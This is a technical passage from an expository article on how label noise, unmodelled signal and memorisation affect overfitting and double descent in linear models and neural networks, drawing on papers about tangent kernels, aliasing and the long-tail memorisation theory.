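Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, uses this approximation to calculate test prediction variance, the average squared change in a trained network's predictions at new inputs when something slightly disturbs its parameters. The disturbance could be rounding or the randomness of training on small batches. For label noise, the derivation has five steps:

1. Start from parameters that fit the clean targets exactly, then add independent errors E with variance σ² to the labels. After a change δ, the remaining misses are E − Jδ.
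2. Minimizing their sum of squares gives JᵀJδ = JᵀE, the usual least-squares equations with J in place of X.
3. Split J into directions vᵢ with singular values sᵢ and matching lists uᵢ. The solution moves the parameters by (uᵢ·E)/sᵢ along each vᵢ. Movement in any other direction leaves the training outputs unchanged, so the minimum-norm solution has none.
4. The prediction at x therefore changes by the sum over i of (1/sᵢ)(g(x)·vᵢ)(uᵢ·E).
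5. Square this and average over the errors. The cross terms vanish, and each (uᵢ·E)² averages σ².

Averaging over new inputs as well gives

test prediction variance ≈ σ² × (B₁₁/s₁² + B₂₂/s₂² + … + B_rr/s_r²)

Here r is the number of nonzero singular values, and Bᵢᵢ is the average of (g(x)·vᵢ)² over new inputs. Label noise increases prediction error most along directions in which the gradients barely vary across the training inputs but do vary across new inputs.

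For a linear model, g(x) is x and J is X. If the features are independent with variance 1, every Bᵢᵢ is 1, and the formula becomes σ² times the sum of 1/sᵢ², which is the earlier result for linear regression. The formula has no term for lost signal because the derivation starts from a network that already fits the clean targets and includes only changes from that point.

### Why wider networks should pass on less noise

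The squared singular values of J are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, whose entries are the dot products of the gradients at each pair of training inputs. Jacot (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the function that computes these dot products stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) extends this result by showing that, in the same limit, the whole network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting parameters.

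Adding parameters tends to raise the smallest singular value because it makes the gradients longer and gives them more directions in which to differ, much as extra features do in linear regression. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) proves that, for deep networks with random weights, the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is at least proportional to the number of parameters between the last two hidden layers, once that number exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. Layers of roughly √n units can therefore be wide enough for this bound to hold.

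Arpit tried to compute the formula for image networks trained on CIFAR-10, using only 2,000 to 4,000 images and a ridge penalty. The numerical method almost never converged because the Jacobians were extremely ill-conditioned, meaning some singular values were tiny compared with others. The proofs assume random weights and idealized inputs, so they may not describe these networks. Tiny singular values are harmless if the gradients at new inputs also barely vary along the same directions, but Arpit could not check this without computing the sum in the formula.

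### Testing the conditions

The derivation assumes that the network already fits the clean targets, but real datasets do not come with clean targets. For image networks, Arpit therefore uses the network's own outputs as the targets, which the network fits by construction, then adds random noise to them and retrains from the existing parameters. This measures how sensitive the network is to new errors, but not any damage that errors in the original labels have already done.

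The change in the parameters must also be small. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tests this on the language model Qwen3-4B by changing one layer to alter the model's score for a chosen word. The linear approximation predicted the change well for small and moderate steps but failed at a step size of 0.1. Longer training can also break the approximation, because with the usual classification loss and no penalty on the parameters, a network's outputs keep growing until it leaves the linear regime. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves that wide classifiers trained with a penalty stay close to their linear approximation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a limit on the gap between a fine-tuned language model and its linear approximation, but also cites evidence that fine-tuning does not always stay linear.

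The last condition is that training finds the minimum-norm change. Gradient descent on the linear approximation would eventually find it, as it does in linear regression. Arpit concedes that modern networks cannot feasibly be trained to reach this exact solution, and instead retrains for a limited time. To ensure that only the label noise differs between runs, Arpit keeps the batches in the same order and switches off dropout, which randomly disables units.

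Arpit tested the formula on a task small enough that the whole Jacobian could be computed. Each input had 20 numbers, the signal was linear, and the networks had between about 19,000 and 2.6 million parameters for 1,000 training examples. Across 50 retraining runs with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the measured variance at new inputs fell with width, as the formula predicted. With noise of 0.1, the variance at new inputs still followed the formula, but the variance at the training inputs rose towards σ² as the wider networks fitted the noisy labels.

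Arpit attributes this difference to the larger changes in the parameters, and suggests that the linear approximation still held. But in an exactly linear model, a fixed training schedule fits the same share of the noise at every σ. Either the approximation had begun to fail, or some of the change measured at the lower noise level came from the networks continuing to learn the clean labels.

### Where the formula stops being useful

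Large label noise can move the parameters so far that the linear approximation no longer holds. Arpit also describes a problem that arises when the approximation holds and the network fits every noisy label. The network's outputs at the training inputs then change by exactly the label errors, so their variance is σ² for every such network and cannot be used to compare them.

Arpit argues that the variance at new inputs must also equal σ² in this case, because Bᵢᵢ is about sᵢ²/n. The two are equal at the training inputs but can differ greatly at new ones. In linear regression with 100 data points and 1,000 independent features of variance 1, sᵢ²/n is about 10 while Bᵢᵢ is 1, and label noise adds about 0.11σ² to the error at new inputs. We can therefore still use the formula to distinguish between interpolating networks if we estimate Bᵢᵢ from new inputs.

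A more basic limit is that the formula only describes retraining near an existing solution. Training from scratch on different noisy labels could lead to quite different parameters, with a different Jacobian. In linear regression, retraining and training from scratch give the same variance because the features never change. The formula suits a network fine-tuned on a small, badly labeled dataset better than the networks of the previous section, which were trained on the wrong labels from the start.

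### Variance at training inputs and test loss

Measuring the variance at the training inputs would avoid the need to collect new inputs. Arpit tested this shortcut in 324 settings, 108 with label noise and 216 with noise from small-batch training. The settings covered three artificial tasks, inputs of 10 to 50 numbers, and networks of different depths and widths. With 1,000 training examples, the variances at training and test inputs nearly matched across more than five orders of magnitude, but with ten examples they often differed widely.

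These experiments compare two measured variances, so they do not test the formula. Arpit also discarded runs that deviated too far from the linear approximation. The two variances agreed even for networks one unit wide. Arpit finds this surprising, but such a network has at most about 60 parameters, and with 1,000 examples the classical formulas, p/n and p/(n − p − 1), also give nearly equal variances. For wide networks, a likely reason for the agreement is that brief retraining fits the errors mainly along the strongest directions, which training and test inputs share.

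Lower variance went with lower test loss only among networks that fitted their training data well. On CIFAR-10, Arpit varied weight decay, dropout and label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels). Stronger settings at first reduced both the variance and the test loss. Beyond some point the networks underfitted, and test loss rose while the variance kept falling, which is the bias-variance trade-off again.

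Arpit also followed one network as it trained on CIFAR-100 with 30% wrong labels. The variance rose to a peak and then fell, and validation accuracy rose for a second time as the variance fell. The formula does not imply that variance and test loss move together, so the evidence for this link comes from the experiments.

### When the features change during training

Researchers call training "lazy" if the gradients stay nearly constant and "feature learning" if they change substantially. The starting weights can determine which occurs. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied labels that depend on a single direction in the inputs, plus random noise. With large starting weights in the output layer, the network at first learned only the best linear approximation to the signal. With small ones, it found the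 relevant direction quickly and fitted the noise much later.

The delay occurs because fitting the noise requires large output weights, on average about √m in size for a network with m hidden units. Weights that start small need a training time proportional to m to grow that large, while the time needed to learn the direction does not depend on m. Wider networks therefore start to overfit later. Once they do, they lose the direction they had learned, and test error rises to that of a model with fixed features. The calculation replaces the network's errors with simpler random functions, but its results closely matched simulations of real two-layer networks.

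*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a proof of a similar sequence for classification. Each input has two parts. One is a fixed pattern whose sign gives the true class, and the other is a random background unrelated to the class. Some training labels are flipped at random. A two-layer convolutional network can learn the pattern, with strength A, and memorise the background of each training example i, with strength Mᵢ. Its score for the label it was given is then roughly

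- A + Mᵢ if the label is correct
- Mᵢ − A if the label is wrong

At first, the parameter updates weight every example about equally. Correct labels raise A and wrong ones lower it, so A grows as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Only example i raises Mᵢ, but its effect is large because the background is much larger than the pattern. The proof assumes that A grows slightly faster than Mᵢ. Every wrong label then has a negative score, so the network predicts the true class of every training example.

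The balance changes because an example's pull is 1/(1 + e^score). Once the correctly labelled examples have high scores, their pull is close to zero, while the wrongly labelled ones still have a strong pull and keep raising their own Mᵢ. Training loss can approach zero only if Mᵢ exceeds A for a constant share of the wrong labels, so the network must eventually memorise them. Stopping training before this happens gives a very low test error. At that point the loss also separates the two groups, because correctly labelled examples have a loss below log 2, the value at a score of zero, and wrongly labelled ones have a loss above it.

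The final test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates, but this depends on unusual test data. Each test input reuses a training example's background with some fresh noise added, so some test inputs carry a background that the network has memorised with the wrong label. The researchers intend this to imitate misleading features that recur in real data. Entirely new backgrounds would be nearly perpendicular to the old ones, so the memorised labels would probably do little harm.

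The sequence also appeared in a standard image network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of labels flipped. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell at first and later rose to 100%. The data model gives all correct examples a shared pattern from the start, which may be why it does not reproduce the reverse order that Liu and Lu found in modular arithmetic.

### Adding label noise on purpose

A network can memorise a wrong label because the label stays the same throughout training. Some training methods instead add new random label errors at every step, which can improve predictions. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) flipped 5% to 20% of labels at each step and raised an image network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 percentage points.

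They explain the gain with a two-layer linear network, and the small network a·b·x shows the main step. Let q be its current miss on an example with x = 1, and η the step size. One training step changes a by −ηqb and b by −ηqa. Multiplying out the squares gives

new (b² − a²) = (1 − η²q²) × old (b² − a²)

In ordinary training, q goes to zero and b² − a² stops changing. With fresh errors, q never settles at zero, so the larger weight keeps shrinking towards the size of the smaller one. In a wide network with standard starting weights, the first-layer weights are the larger ones. As they shrink, the network leaves the lazy regime, and its hidden units then line up with the signal. In an experiment on 64 images, a network trained without added noise closely followed its linear approximation, while one trained with noise did not.

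Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, prove that randomly flipping labels afresh at each training step can also limit memorisation. Their inputs combine a weak pattern with a background, all the stored labels are correct, and test inputs have new backgrounds. Ordinary gradient descent memorises the backgrounds, and although its training loss approaches zero, its test error stays at 24% or more. If each label instead flips with a small probability at every step, the test error becomes very small when the number of input dimensions is much larger than the square of the number of examples.

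The main part of the argument is about how strongly the network memorises one example. Suppose its score for the correct label is s. A training step with the correct label strengthens the memory in proportion to 1/(1 + e^s), and a step with the flipped label weakens it in proportion to 1/(1 + e^−s). If flips have probability h, the two effects balance on average when e^s = (1 − h)/h. With 10% flips, they balance at a score of about 2.2, where the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%. Above that score, memorisation tends to fall back. Huang and colleagues use a standard bound on random sequences with no upward drift to show that memorisation stays limited throughout training. For the pattern, they can average the flips over the whole training set because all the examples share it, and they prove that its strength keeps growing.

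In the paper's simulation with 200 examples and 2,000 dimensions, training loss with fresh flips hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with added visual noise, the advantage of fresh flips grew with the amount of noise. The proof covers only a two-layer network with one particular activation function. It also does not show that wrong labels stored in a dataset are useful, since those stay the same at every step.

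## Overfitting when the labels are correct

Premise 1 implies that a model overfits only by fitting random error. This had to be true in the ten-point example, because the polynomial could represent the straight-line signal exactly. But a model that cannot represent the signal can overfit even when every label is exact.

Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with the curve

y = 2x + cos(25x)

for x between −1 and 1, a rising line with a fast ripple on top. They fitted polynomials with 1 to 200 parameters. The smallest ones miss the ripple. As the number of parameters p approaches the number of data points n, the fitted curve gets closer to the training points but swings widely between them, and the swings depend on which inputs are in the training set. Test error peaks near p = n. Beyond that point it falls again, because the minimum-norm solution swings less.

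### How a missing ripple distorts the fit

Suppose we fit a straight line to two exact points on this curve, at x = 0 and x = 0.1, where the labels are 1 and −0.601. The best straight line over the whole interval is almost exactly 2x, but the line through these two points is 1 − 16.01x. At x = 1 it predicts −15.01, while the true value is 2.99. The label weights are −9 and 10, as in the earlier two-point example, but here they amplify the ripple instead of a recording error.

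The distortion can also be mild. At ten evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1, cos(25x) has the same values as −cos(3.27x), a much slower wave. If the labels come from 2x + cos(25x), the degree-nine polynomial through them is therefore nearly identical to 2x − cos(3.27x). Its training error is zero and its average squared error over the interval is 1.03, compared with 0.52 for a straight line fitted to the same labels.

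The harm from the ripple also depends on the amount of data. A polynomial of degree 40 can follow cos(25x) on this interval almost perfectly. With 100 exact data points, a model at p = n would capture almost all of the function, and in exact arithmetic the peak should disappear.

### The generalized aliasing decomposition

Engineers call the confusion of a fast wave with a slow one aliasing. Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design*, extend the idea to any linear model. They write the true function as a sum over a complete list of basis functions, such as all powers of x. The model uses p of these functions, whose true coefficients are b. The coefficients of all the others are c. If X holds the values of the modelled functions at the training inputs and Z those of the unmodelled ones, the labels are

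Y = Xb + Zc

The fitted coefficients are X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the matrix that turns labels into the least-squares solution, or into the minimum-norm solution if p exceeds n. Substituting for Y gives

fitted coefficients = X⁺Xb + Ac, where A = X⁺Z

Each column of the aliasing operator A shows how much each fitted coefficient changes because of one unmodelled function with a coefficient of 1. For the two-point line, the column for cos(25x) is (1.00, −18.01), so cos(25x) raises the intercept by 1.00 and lowers the slope by 18.01.

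The total error in the coefficients then has three parts:

- Model insufficiency is c itself, the signal that the model leaves out. It can only shrink as the model grows.
- Data insufficiency is (I − X⁺X)b, the modelled signal in directions that the training inputs do not cover. This is the lost signal of the earlier sections, and it is zero while the columns of X are linearly independent.
- Aliasing is Ac, the unmodelled signal that the fit has assigned to the wrong functions.

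This derivation does not require c to be random. Zc can include random label errors or a ripple, and A is the same in both cases because it depends only on the inputs, the basis functions and the fitting method.

Aliasing, like the variance from label noise, usually peaks at p = n because the smallest nonzero singular value of X is usually lowest there. Transtrum and colleagues prove that, whatever the order in which functions are added to the model, a new function can lower this singular value only if its values at the training inputs are linearly independent of those of the functions already in the model, and can raise it only if they are linearly dependent.

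The peak does not always appear. The discrete Fourier transform is at the threshold because it fits exactly as many waves as there are data points. But when the samples are evenly spaced, the waves are perpendicular, so X has no small singular values. Transtrum and colleagues solved a simple differential equation using sine waves and 32 evenly spaced points, and the error was lowest exactly at the threshold. When they moved the points slightly at random, a peak appeared there instead.

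### Predicting the energy of alloys

They also applied the decomposition to alloys of platinum and copper. The task is to predict an alloy's formation enthalpy, the energy released or absorbed when it forms, from the arrangement of its atoms. Researchers usually calculate these energies from quantum mechanics, so the labels contain no measurement error. There are 2,346 distinct arrangements with up to ten atomic sites. The model adds up contributions from pairs of atoms, triplets and larger groups. Transtrum and colleagues trained it on 600 arrangements.

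When they added the groups in random order, test error followed ordinary double descent, with a peak at 600 parameters and the lowest error for the largest model. Materials scientists instead add pairs before triplets and small groups before large ones. In that order, test error had several peaks, with low points near 50 and 300 parameters and nothing unusual at 600. The peaks occurred where the added functions changed from independent to dependent. The best model in this order was small, and it had lower test error than the best model in random order.

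The size of A closely tracked the error, and calculating it requires no labels. A researcher could therefore identify the model sizes likely to have large errors before running any quantum-mechanical calculations. However, the proofs cover only linear models, and the size of A describes the worst case over all possible signals, while the actual error also depends on c.

### Double descent without label noise

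For linear regression on random features there is an exact formula. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, consider labels that depend on D independent, normally distributed features, of which the model uses only p. Let s be the variance of the signal from the features it uses and u the variance from those it omits. Then

test error = (u + σ²)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2

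test error = s(1 − n/p) + (u + σ²)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2

Between these ranges the expected error is infinite. The noise variance σ² appears only in the sum u + σ², so the peak remains when σ² is zero, provided the model omits some of the signal. The table gives the formula's values for 40 data points and 100 features with a total signal variance of 1, where the p features are chosen at random.

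| Features used p | Excess risk, no label noise | Excess risk, noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 2.69 |
| 38 | 24.2 | 62.2 |
| 40 | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 23.8 | 63.8 |
| 60 | 1.44 | 3.55 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.28 |

The peak appears even without label noise, but noise makes it more than twice as high. The full model has the lowest error when there is no noise, but with a noise variance of 1, no model does better than predicting zero. As with the alloys, the order of the features matters. When Belkin and colleagues added the most useful features first, the lowest error came at or below p = n.

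Signal can act like noise even if the model includes every relevant feature. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) simulated data with exact labels, where the inputs had 10 strong directions, 100 weaker ones and 10,000 very weak ones. The signal's coefficients were largest along the very weak directions, which the model could not learn from a few hundred examples. This unlearned signal distorted the model's coefficients along the other directions, and test error rose and fell as the number of examples increased.

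Autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their inputs, are another example. The label is the input itself, so it cannot be wrong. Henighan and others found double descent in small autoencoders, whose narrow middle layer cannot carry all the information. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss this study and conclude that double descent does not require random noise, and that errors the model class cannot avoid are enough.

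Excess risk can peak near p = n even when the labels are exact and the model can represent the signal perfectly. In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues trained linear models in this setting by gradient descent on 20 examples, with up to 100 features. Gradient descent learns slowly along directions with small singular values, so stopping after a fixed number of steps leaves errors there. With a step size of 0.05, 1,000 steps remove almost all the error along a direction where the average squared input is 0.1, but only about 10% of the squared error where it is 0.001. Near p = n, the smallest singular value is close to zero, and the excess risk peaks. The labels contain no errors to fit, so this peak comes from incomplete training. Kuzborskij and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the excess risk. Label noise adds terms to this bound that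 grow sharply near p = n.

The evidence is more mixed for networks that learn their features. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs, using labels generated by a network of the same kind with fewer hidden units. In their simulations, test error fell and then rose during training even with exact labels, and label noise made the rise larger. But when they varied the number of examples, the double-descent peak appeared only with substantial label noise. They could not determine exactly when the peak occurs, and suggest that it may depend on the regularization strength as well as the noise.

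The earlier peak on CIFAR-100 without added noise is a less clean test, because large image datasets contain some labeling errors of their own.

### Is unmodelled signal just another kind of noise?

A defender of the classical account can reply that all these models fit noise, if noise includes any part of the signal that the model cannot represent. Abu-Mostafa calls this part "deterministic noise", as opposed to the "stochastic noise" of random errors. The two kinds have similar effects and remedies. Ridge regression, for instance, limits the influence of small singular values whichever kind of noise they amplify.

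Belkin and colleagues' formula supports this reply, because omitted features enter it exactly as random errors do. The model's inputs don't include these features, just as they didn't include a house's location in the first section.

The reply works less well when the input fully determines the label, as with 2x + cos(25x). The ripple differs from random error in at least three ways:

- It recurs. If we measure the label at x = 0 a thousand times, every reading is 1, so averaging does not bring it closer to the 0 that the line 2x requires. A new label at a training input is also identical to the old one, so copying it pays. Premise 4 relies on new errors being independent of old ones, which is false here.
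- It depends on the model. If we add cos(25x) to the list of features, the "noise" becomes signal. Transtrum and colleagues emphasize that unmodelled signal shrinks as the model grows, whereas the variance of random noise does not.
- Its size does not determine the damage. With ten evenly spaced points, the ripple moves the polynomial's prediction halfway between the first two points by 0.97. Random errors with the same average square would typically move it by about 4.6. For the two-point line the comparison goes the other way, with 17 for the ripple and about 12 for random errors.

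Transtrum and colleagues add that some unmodelled signals, such as rounding errors in computer arithmetic, have no natural probability distribution. Rounding errors are tiny, but aliasing can magnify them into large errors in the fitted curve.

Another objection is that if noise means everything the model class cannot represent, no experiment could count against the claim that overfitting is fitting noise. Moore's definition in the first section has the same problem. For least squares with p below n, the prediction error is by algebra a weighted sum of the residuals of the best model in the class, and calling those residuals noise does not explain the error.

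The causal claim is different because we can test it. If random label errors cause the harm, removing them should remove it. In the table above, removing them reduces the excess risk at p = 38 from 62.2 to 24.2, so label noise causes more than half of the harm in that case and unmodelled signal causes the rest. The models in the polynomial and autoencoder examples overfit without any label errors. Label errors therefore don't cause every case of overfitting, but good evidence, including the earlier deep-network experiments, supports the claim that they make it worse.

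### When near-zero training error is necessary

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, describe tasks on which fitting the training data very closely is necessary, whereas in the classical account it is at best harmless. They study kernel ridge regression and assume that the i-th strongest feature has variance i^−α and that the share of the signal along it is proportional to i^−β. A larger β makes the task easier because more of the signal lies along the strong features.

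Let r be the noise variance divided by the test error that the interpolating model would have if the labels were exact. They find that, as the data grow, the best ratio of training error to test error goes to zero if and only if

r ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1))

With α = 1.5 and β = 1.8, the limit is 0.4, so interpolation is the best choice as long as the noise variance is at most 40% of the error that the unlearned signal causes. As in the earlier hidden-variable model, the many weak features already provide enough of a ridge penalty. This result is stronger than benign overfitting, in which interpolation does almost no harm, because here a model that does not nearly interpolate has a higher test error even as the dataset grows without bound.

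If the amount of noise stays fixed, however, the condition eventually fails. The error from unlearned signal shrinks in proportion to n^−(β−1). For β = 1.8, it falls by a factor of about 6.3 with every tenfold increase in data, so an r of 0.1 with 1,000 examples rises to about 0.63 with 10,000. Some regularization is then better than interpolation. Simon and colleagues therefore let the noise shrink as the data grow.

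Their result also gives a lower limit on how much worse a model does when it fits the training data less closely. For α = 1.5, a model whose training error is a quarter of its test error does at least 2.8% worse than the best one. This limit is small, but the true gap may be larger.

The theory was tested on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, using a kernel derived from convolutional networks. With the original labels, test error was lowest when training error was close to zero on all three datasets. With added label noise, the model with the lowest test error had some training error, as the formula predicts. The power laws also closely predicted how test error changed with the penalty. The experiments used kernel models with fixed features, so they do not directly cover networks that learn their features.

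### Memorising rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives another reason to fit labels that cannot be predicted from the rest of the data. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that a large share of their examples belong to rare types. A collection of bird photographs may contain thousands of pigeons and one heron. If nothing else in the data resembles the heron, the model can label it correctly only by memorising it. Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as the probability that the trained model gives it its training label, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training.

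Whether memorising the heron helps depends on how common such pictures are. If they make up about one in n of all new pictures, memorising one improves predictions on the others, but if no similar picture appears again, memorising it does not help. A single example is not enough to determine which is the case, so a learner must memorise both kinds to get the benefit.

Feldman calculates how much the test error rises when a model doesn't fit training examples that are the only one of their type. Suppose there are 50,000 types, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has n = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the test error on average. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on all of these examples is still right a tenth of the time,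 so its test error is about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

The argument extends to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its type and its label is more likely right than wrong, the best policy is to memorise the label, even though this sometimes stores an error. If a mislabelled example has many others of its type, the model can infer the correct label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. Feldman notes that the extra error from not fitting is proportional to the margin by which the given label is the most likely one. With two classes and 10% random flips, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

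Feldman also cites indirect evidence from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. In one study, such a method lowered the models' accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. These methods also disturb training in other ways, so part of the drop may be unrelated to memorisation.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory directly. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Every network was trained on a random 70% of the examples, because leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. They also used these networks to measure how much each training example affects accuracy on each test example.

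On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised examples helped accuracy more than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures. The difference is modest, and it measures the effect of including the examples in training, which may not equal the effect of fitting them exactly.

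The theory also predicts that many test examples should depend on one particular training example. Feldman and Zhang searched ImageNet for pairs in which the training example was memorised and raised the accuracy on a test example of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs involving 1,462 test examples, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those test examples depended on a single training example. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples.

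To save computing time, they also tried retraining only the last layer of a network on fixed features. This did not detect memorised examples at all, so most of the memorisation seems to occur in the earlier layers.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applies the same test design to language tasks, where researchers had usually treated memorization as an obstacle to generalization. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) says that models tend to memorize both rare and mislabeled examples because neither resembles the rest of the data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, which would make Feldman's estimate of the benefit too low.
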